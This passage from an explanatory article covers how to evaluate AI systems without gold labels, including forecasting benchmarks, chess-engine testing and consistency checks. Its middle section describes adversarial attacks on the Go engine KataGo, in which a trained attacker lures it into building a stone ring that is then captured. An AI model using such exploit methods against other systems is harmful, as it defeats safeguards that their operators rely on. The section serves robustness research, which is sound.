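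The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On 11 August Cassi's system led on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026).

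This comparison rests on little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Cassi's lead is about 0.005 on the Brier scale. Detecting a gap that small would take about 8,000 shared questions if the standard deviation is 0.15, or about 1,500 if it is 0.065, which is roughly the value that the superforecasters' results against the market imply.

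Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

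A more basic problem is that forecasters on the main leaderboard see the market price, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

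The labels here are accurate, but they don't show whether a forecaster worked out a probability or copied it from the crowd. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring models on how much they improve on the crowd's forecast, which removes any reward for copying.

Scores from different months aren't comparable either. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026. In August they scored 75.6, even though their forecasts had not changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which shifted the whole scale.

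### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus recruits professional forecasters each season and hides their forecasts from the bots. The ten professionals form one team, and the ten best bots form another. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the questions both teams answer can't get a bot onto the team.

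| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These are points per question on Metaculus's scale, where 0 means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of about ±6 points. The summer result therefore rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either team could still be several points better.

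Narrowing this down would take years. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Detecting a true gap of 1 point would take about 2,600 questions, or nearly nine years at three seasons a year, and the bots would change many times during that period.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

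Bots did better in the 2026 summer Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, where bots can compete but not win prizes. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, a bot called laertes was in first place on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time one had won. This is weaker evidence about the typical gap than the team comparison, because winning a large tournament usually takes some luck.

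The spring bot tournament had a $50,000 prize pool and 297 scored questions, or about $168 per question. That is close to LexRubric's $177 per legal item, but the same outcomes were used to grade all 173 bots. The prizes also paid for entrants' work rather than for the labels, which required only the time to write each question and look up its answer. The professionals' time is additional.

### Models that retire before the answer arrives

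A label from a real outcome may take little work to obtain, but it can arrive too late to be useful. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main leaderboard only after 50 days, although a preliminary ranking on dataset questions is usually ready after about 10. OpenAI's entry in First Proof was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October. A one-year question posed in June would therefore resolve about eight months after a newer model had replaced the June entry.

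Evaluators who want quick results have to ask questions that resolve soon, which may measure a different skill from long-range forecasting. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, leaving little to predict. Good Judgment complains that other market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking things up in a database. A model could be excellent at these questions and poor at judging how a trade dispute will develop over five years, a skill that takes at least five years to measure.

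Evaluators can check immediately whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Testing on past events

A backtest avoids the wait by giving a model only the information available on some past date and asking about events that have since happened. But the answers can leak. Suppose a model would average a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage, but it already knows the answers to 5% of the questions and scores 0 on them. Its average falls to 0.19. The leak alone produces the same 0.01 gap that takes about 1,760 questions to detect, with no difference in forecasting skill.

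Some leaks come from the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2025 backtest that asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question could have resolved by then only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. An evaluator can prevent it by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer.

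Writing questions from old news articles causes a different bias, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers that used such clues were right on more than 80% of yes-or-no questions from that dataset.

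Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, even though the date became politically famous only in 2021. One result was misdated. Another was an old article about the Electoral College, which the search engine presumably ranked highly because of what happened later. Filtering out misdated pages would not fix this ranking problem, since the article's date is correct.

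The model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit. It is safer to use only events after the model's release, but for a new model there are hardly any.

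*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also warns that hiding later documents from a model doesn't remove what it learned in training. Leaks don't necessarily change the ranking of models, and Paleka and colleagues don't claim to prove that earlier results were inflated. But some models may benefit from leaks more than others, and an evaluator can't easily tell which.

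### Proteins in the laboratory

In experimental science, the evaluator can often produce the outcome instead of waiting for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five target proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so the result measures the combined performance of the models, not that of GPT-6.2 alone.

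If the 322 designs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 8% to 15%. The uncertainty is larger because success depended heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If each target got the same number of designs, success rates ranged from 28% to under 2%.

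This makes comparisons between experiments risky. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. A different mix of targets could easily produce a difference of that size. To compare the two models fairly, a laboratory would have to test their designs against the same targets.

OpenAI's figures don't include the price of the tests. At an assumed $200 per design, testing 322 would cost about $64,000. Distinguishing a model with an 11% success rate from one with 13% would take about 4,100 designs from each, or $1.65 million in total. Ordinary design work won't produce that many labels, because current methods can often find a binder with only tens of designs per target (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*).

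Binding is also only the first requirement for a useful drug. Later tests must show that the protein is stable, does not interact with other molecules, has the intended biological effect and is safe. These labels are slower and more expensive to obtain, so a model's binding score may be a poor guide to how many of its designs would become medicines.

Researchers tend to choose experiments whose results are easy to read. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI and the laboratory company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments, they worked with a protein that glows green, which gives a fast and unambiguous signal. The automated laboratory ran about 36,000 experiments, according to R&D World. Most questions in biology, including which experiment would be best to run, have no fast and unambiguous signal.

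### Trading results and repeated studies

Financial markets produce labels every day, but the labels are extremely noisy. Traders often describe a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Detecting a real edge with 80% power takes about (2.80/*S*)² years of returns, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio. That is about 8 years for a ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, and 31 years for 0.5.

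Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, recounts how $35 became $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi and how one fund beat the market by 25%, but notes that these results could be luck. People hear about the traders who do best, and among 1,000 traders with no skill, about 23 would finish a year more than two standard deviations ahead.

An evaluator who tests a model through live trading can look up the returns for free, but has to pay trading fees and may lose the money invested. Backtests avoid those losses but bring back the risk that the outcomes were in the model's training data. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, warns that many studies report accurate predictions without realistically accounting for trading costs, which can make a model lose money even if it predicts prices slightly better than chance.

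Repeating published studies can show whether a model correctly predicted which findings are real. But replications with 80% power miss one real effect in five, and about one false effect in 40 will appear to replicate in the original direction. If half the effects were real, even a model that knew which ones were would get an average Brier score of about 0.09 at best, instead of 0. The labels are also slow to produce. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project took some 270 researchers several years to repeat 100 psychology studies.

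### Where outcomes give no answer

If nobody follows a model's advice, there is no outcome to judge it by. If a model advises a German grocery chain to expand into Italy and the board refuses, nobody will find out whether the expansion would have worked. Even if the board agrees and the shops fail, staying out of Italy might have been worse. One remedy is to follow the advice in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those of the other cases. This is feasible for a model that suggests prices for thousands of products, but not for a one-off decision such as expanding into Italy.

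Rare disasters leave too few outcomes to learn from, and safety tests have the same problem with rare failures. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, it would take about 254 years without the catastrophe to shift the odds tenfold towards the second forecaster.

The average Brier score also gives rare events little weight. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. An evaluator who cares about disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

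Near-term questions are an imperfect substitute for long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and could grade 38 near-term questions by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and both underestimated progress in AI. These results are useful evidence about their judgement, but they can't show which group is right about a catastrophe decades away.

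Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a health agency acts on an 80% forecast of an epidemic and prevents it, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64 for a warning that may have been correct and saved lives. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. An evaluator can instead ask what would happen if nobody intervened, but once somebody does, there is no outcome to score the answer against. Keeping forecasts secret until the event is over works for a test, but not for a system whose forecasts people use.

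## How game engines stronger than any human are measured

Games such as chess and Go also have outcomes that nobody knows in advance, but a game can be over within minutes. Engines, the programs that play these games, are much stronger than any human, so even a world champion can't reliably judge whether an engine chose the best move. However, a simple program can apply the rules to determine who won. Each result is therefore a gold label for the whole game, even if nobody can reliably label its individual moves.

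### From results to ratings

An Elo rating summarises a player's results in one number. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. For scale, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000, and note that there are generally fewer than five people above 2800.

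Most improvements to a top engine are small. A lead of 5 Elo points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0125)), or about 50.72%. If the two engines draw 60% of their games, the variance of the score per game is about 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Detecting the lead with 80% power then takes 2.80² × 0.1/0.0072², or about 15,000 games.

Inverting the formula gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) points for a score of *s*. Schröder's forum post *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports the results of 27,000 games between Stockfish, the leading chess engine, and other engines. Stockfish won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398, for a score of 63.8%. This puts it about 98 points above its average opponent, with a margin of about ±2.5 points if the games were independent.

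Producing these labels takes only computing time. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, the system that tests proposed changes to Stockfish. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, one processor core plays four short games in about two minutes, so 15,000 games take about 125 core-hours. At an assumed 2 cents per core-hour, the games would cost $2.50. The same number of expert verdicts at $100 each would cost $1.5 million.

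### Stopping a test early

A test with a fixed number of games wastes many of them when one version is clearly better. But an evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test after every game, and stops at the first significant result, will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Stockfish's developers avoid this with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which accounts for repeated checking.

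The developer states two hypotheses, for example that a new version is equal in strength to the old one or that it is 5 points stronger. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how many times more probable they are under the second hypothesis than under the first. For a 5% risk of each kind of error, games continue until this ratio either reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), in which case the change passes, or falls to 1/19, in which case it fails.

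If 60% of games are draws, a fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 20,900 games. The SPRT takes about 10,200 on average if either hypothesis is exactly right, and about 1,600 if the new version is 20 points stronger. It takes longest, about 16,700 games on average, when the true lead is 2.5 points, halfway between the hypotheses.

Fishtest can test for much smaller gains. In an example from Stockfish's *Useful data*, the hypotheses are −0.5 and 1.5 points, and a change that makes the engine 0.24% faster has an even chance of passing. Such a test would take about 105,000 games on average under the assumptions above. Most changes that pass must then pass a second test with longer games.

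A change to an engine is more likely to pass if it gets lucky in testing, so the estimated gains of the changes that pass usually add up to more than the engine's total improvement. The Stockfish project advises developers to stop after four or five attempts at the same idea, because each attempt is another chance for a useless change to pass. Evaluators who try many prompts or settings and report the best result have the same problem.

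### Paired openings and draws

Testers start games from a large collection of opening positions, called a book, and play each opening twice with the colours swapped. If a position favours White, each version of the engine gets the advantage once.

The two games in a pair are not independent, so the statistics have to treat each pair as a single observation. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a model with five possible results per pair, from two losses to two wins, in which a win and a loss count the same as two draws. Grant's *Self testing vs Gauntlets* cites this model in reply to the objection that the SPRT wrongly assumes independent games.

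Suppose two versions play 100 pairs of games. In 70 pairs each version wins once, in 18 the new version wins one game and draws the other, and in 12 the old version does the same. The new version scores 51.5%. The standard error is 3.3 points if the 200 games are treated as independent, but 1.4 points if the calculation uses the 100 pairs. The paired error is smaller because most of the wins and losses came from the openings, whose effect cancels out within each pair.

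The best engines draw almost every game when they start from balanced openings. A post in the forum thread *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* describes a test in which Stockfish 16 won 12 times as many games as it lost against Stockfish 15, but finished less than 10 Elo points ahead. Those figures imply that about 97% of the games were draws. According to the post, the gap is about 50 Elo points with openings that give one side a clear advantage.

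Neither figure is the true gap, because a rating difference depends on the openings. The number of games needed to detect a gap depends on the difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of a single game, which Fishtest expresses as "normalized Elo". Draws shrink both the score difference and the standard deviation. Even with 97% draws, the smaller gap takes only about 330 games to detect, compared with about 150 for the 50-point gap with 60% draws. Unbalanced openings therefore reduce the number of games needed, but by less than the fivefold difference between the rating gaps suggests.

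Stockfish's developers now use such openings. One forum post, *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, cites three comparisons of 60,000 games each that favoured these openings. When announcing Stockfish 19, the team reported a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost.

### What a rating leaves out

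A rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. One network for the Go engine KataGo is rated about 13,489 and a smaller one about 7,098. Taken literally, the gap means that the smaller network would score about one point in 10¹⁶ games, a rate nobody has measured. Such a scale has to link distant players through others of intermediate strength.

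Ratings on the human scale can depend on similar chains of comparisons. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts one version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero at about 3050, based on its score of about 59% against a version of Stockfish that someone else had already placed on the human scale. Any error in that earlier estimate carries over to Leela's rating.

A rating also doesn't measure how far a player is from perfect play. After researchers solved Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, they found that the two top programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Experts had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

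A single rating for each player can't describe a set of players in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers found this pattern when they attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine.

### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The Elo formula would put a player with that win rate about 620 points above KataGo, but the attacker loses to human amateurs.

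The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

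More search reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (95% interval 58% to 83%).

People had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, apparently without exploiting this weakness. Ordinary strong opponents don't play in a way that exposes it, so the weakness had little effect on KataGo's rating. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's own training compute, but no expert had to judge a move because the result of each game showed which attacks worked.

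KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then almost always lost, but Wang and colleagues retrained it until it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new engine on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

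| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker, not in the table, used a different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits.

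The defences made attacks harder, but KataGo's good record against known attacks was poor evidence of safety against new ones. After the nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker that used less than 5% of KataGo's training compute won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. An evaluator therefore has to train a new attacker against each defended version, and even if that attacker fails, a better one might succeed.

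Leela also has weaknesses that its high rating doesn't reveal. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that it often misjudges endgames involving zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate even after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single wrong first move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela can also evaluate equivalent positions differently.

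### Measuring the distance from perfect play

A few games have a complete or partial oracle. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, but endgame tablebases give the exact result of every position with few enough pieces. Their makers work backwards from final positions, such as checkmates. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced a free tablebase for positions with up to seven pieces.

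Anderson and colleagues used six-piece tablebases to measure human mistakes. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments.

Higher-rated players blundered less, but the difficulty of the position mattered more. When 90% of the legal moves were blunders, players rated 2700 blundered more often than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. An evaluator therefore learns little about skill from an error rate without also knowing how hard the positions were.

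Sadmine, Husna and Müller ran a similar test on engines in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), using positions with three to five pieces. Without any search, Stockfish's network chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions, and Leela's did so in 1.32%. In drawn positions, Stockfish's network chose a losing move 1.67% of the time and Leela's 1.07%. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four endgames where the researchers added a search of up to 400 positions. Full-strength engines search much more than that, so the rates without search greatly overstate how often they make mistakes.

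Go has exact solvers for some endgames in which secure stones divide the board into separate regions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) had KataGo play against such a solver from positions KataGo could win with perfect play. With 500 visits per move, KataGo won 90.8% of games from one set of positions and all games from an easier set. On 22 difficult textbook problems, its stronger network found a correct move 74% of the time with 100 visits. More search improved the results at first, then worsened them.

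Losing about one won game in eleven is a surprisingly high rate for an engine far stronger than any human. But the positions are unusual, because half a point decides many of them and none resembles the opening or middle of a normal game. Neither tablebases nor these solvers can measure errors in those phases, where much of the play takes place.

### A deeper search as referee

When no oracle covers a position, researchers can judge moves with a strong engine or with a deeper search by the same engine. Stockfish's developers do something similar in training, using a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions of positions. These scores are closer to an AI judge's verdicts than to gold labels. Anderson and colleagues note that an engine may prefer one move to another even when both lead to the same result with perfect play, so choosing the less favoured move isn't necessarily a mistake.

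In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to rank world champions by the quality of their moves. An Oxford expert rejected the method as unsound in a reply published in ChessBase's *Computer analysis of world champions*. Guid, Perez and Bratko later examined how far readers could trust Crafty's analysis.

One check on an engine's ranking of players is to repeat the analysis at several search depths. According to ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, if the ranking stays the same as the search deepens, a stronger engine would probably produce it too. This is reasonable for mistakes that deeper search corrects, but the check can't reveal a mistake that persists at every depth. KataGo misevaluated its rings of stones even at 10 million visits, so using KataGo to judge players could have given results that were stable but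 wrong.

Tablebases can show how often a referee errs in endgames, but a correction based on endgames may not hold for the middle of the game. Debiasing requires gold labels for a random sample of the positions the evaluator cares about, and nobody can supply them for most of those positions.

### Language models at the board

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, opened Game Arena in August 2025 to rank language models by having them play each other, starting with chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, favors games because the results are objective and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Unlike a written exam, a game can't saturate with every model getting full marks, because two models can't both win it.

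Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying the chess ranking used at least 40 per pair. Models in that ranking received the game as text and had no tools. If two models are equal and never draw, 100 games measure the gap between them to within about 70 Elo points, and 40 games to within about 110. Each model's overall rating is more precise because it combines results against all its opponents.

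The launch also included a knockout tournament, won by OpenAI's o3, with at most four games per match (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*). A model that beats its opponent in 60% of games, with no draws, would win such a match outright only 48% of the time. The tournament was therefore much weaker evidence than the full ranking.

In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Werewolf is played through ordinary conversation but still has an objective result. Because teams win or lose together, it takes many games with different teammates to separate one player's skill from the others'. In poker, the luck of the deal adds noise. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings at the time. Google makes these models and helps run the contest, but outsiders can check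 a chess result by replaying the moves.

These ratings are also relative to the pool, so a model can lead the chess ranking and still be much weaker than Stockfish or a good human player outside the pool. Being good at chess or Werewolf doesn't show that a model can write a sound legal memo.

### Contests without a rule for winning

Some of the methods for testing engines work for any paired comparison. Suppose experts compare memos from two models, and an evaluator wants to know whether the first model wins 50% or 60% of comparisons. With a 5% risk of mistaking either rate for the other, a fixed-length test takes about 265 comparisons. A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can stop early, takes about 130 on average if one of the two rates is correct. At $100 per comparison, the SPRT would save about $13,500 on average, but it works only if the experts' verdicts arrive one at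 a time or in small batches.

The labels are no easier to obtain. No rule determines which of two memos wins, so an expert or an AI judge has to choose, as in GDPval's pairwise grading. A rating based on those choices measures how well the models do with that judge. If one model wins 70% of comparisons on merit, its true lead is 147 Elo points. A judge who picks the better memo only 74% of the time, and errs at random, would give it about 60% of the wins and a lead of 68 points. A judge who favours longer memos could put the worse model ahead.

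Searching for weaknesses is harder outside games for the same reason. The program that attacked KataGo learned from millions of positions because every win could be determined from the rules. A program trained to find bad legal advice would need a reliable way to recognise it. If an AI judged the advice, the program might learn to find good memos that the AI wrongly rejects, and a lawyer would have to read them to distinguish them from bad ones.

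Evaluators can sometimes turn useful work into a contest with a clear winner. In a negotiation exercise, for example, they can assign each side a payoff for every possible deal. In a security exercise, one model can guard a secret file while another tries to read it. The rules determine the labels, but someone still has to decide whether the payoffs reflect what a real client would want, or whether reading that file is a fair test of an attacker's skill.

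## Checking answers for consistency when no answer is known

Although nobody can reliably label a chess engine's individual moves, evaluators can find some of its mistakes without knowing the right answers. They have the engine evaluate two positions that must have the same value, and if the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. This is called a consistency check, and it tests whether a model's answers to related items could all be true together.

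### What a contradiction proves

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr set out the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator finds inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … that stand in some relation *P*, which a person can verify without knowing the answers. Whenever *P* holds, the true answers must satisfy another relation, *Q*. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers satisfy *Q* too:

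*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the football World Cup. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage must have at least one number wrong, though nobody can tell which.

Contradictions also set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose an evaluator tests *N* pairs of items, no item appears in more than one pair, and a share *v* of the pairs are in violation. Each of those *vN* pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least *vN* of the 2*N* answers are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least

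*vN*/(2*N*) = *v*/2

If 60 of 500 pairs violate the consistency check, at least 60 of the 1,000 answers, or 6%, are wrong. If the pairs are a random sample, the 95% interval for the violation rate *v* is about 9% to 15%, so the error rate on all such items is very probably above 4.5%.

The bound fails if pairs share an answer. If one wrong answer conflicts with nine right ones, all nine pairs are inconsistent, although only one answer in ten is wrong.

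Consistency checks give no useful upper limit on a model's error rate. When a model answers a yes-or-no question and its negation, exactly one answer is wrong if the two contradict each other, but if they are consistent, both could be right or both could be wrong. If *v* is the share of pairs that are contradictory, the error rate can be anything from *v*/2 to 1 − *v*/2. In this example, *v* is 12%, so the range is 6% to 94%.

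### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They let it search 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play.

Three of their checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the value of the position. Making the move Leela recommends should barely change it. Swapping the roles of White and Black shouldn't change it at all. The fourth check used 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling, whose value stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected.

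| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

If two evaluations that should match differ by more than 0.1, at least one is off by more than 0.05. The forced-move result therefore implies that at least 0.2% of those evaluations were that far off, assuming no position appeared in two pairs. In the board-transformation test, each position had seven transformed versions, so one bad evaluation among the eight could explain a violation. The 6.1% violation rate therefore implies that at least about 0.8% of those evaluations were bad.

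Large contradictions were rare but could lose a game. In one master-level position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put the chance at 0%, because White could now force a quick win.

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 positions to 3,200, cut the failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. At 3,200 positions, 0.5% of the evaluations still changed by more than 0.1.

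A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest contradictions and varies them, found failures at a higher rate than random sampling. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per evaluation, 0.09% of the positions the algorithm tried had differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% in a random search. Such a search is good for finding faults, but its violation rate can't be used to estimate how often Leela errs in ordinary positions.

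Consistency also differs from strength. The researchers gave two versions of Stockfish enough search to match Leela in play. The version with a neural network changed its evaluation by more than 0.1 after 15.8% of recommended moves, and the version with handwritten rules after 8.5%. Judging these equally strong engines by consistency would have made the handwritten version look stronger.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

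Language models contradicted themselves far more often in 2023. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its negation. The sum of the two differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's conditional probabilities violated Bayes' rule by a similar amount in 58.8% of cases.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Lawyers can disagree about who deserves bail and still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it. The forecasting and bail experiments together cost less than $2,000 in OpenAI fees.

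Newer models do well on the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on whether their probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event fit together. Consistency is harder when related questions are asked separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 this way and found that its forecasts for an event and for the opposite were inconsistent, with a mean squared error of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points.

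### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Evaluators would not have to wait for outcomes if consistency scores predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using forecasters built on eight models and questions whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, this is

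−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

The formula gives 0 when *p* + *q* = 1. It gives about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%. Both sums are 10 points away from 100%, but an error of that size matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

The table shows how closely each violation score tracked the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the violations predicted accuracy perfectly.

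| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

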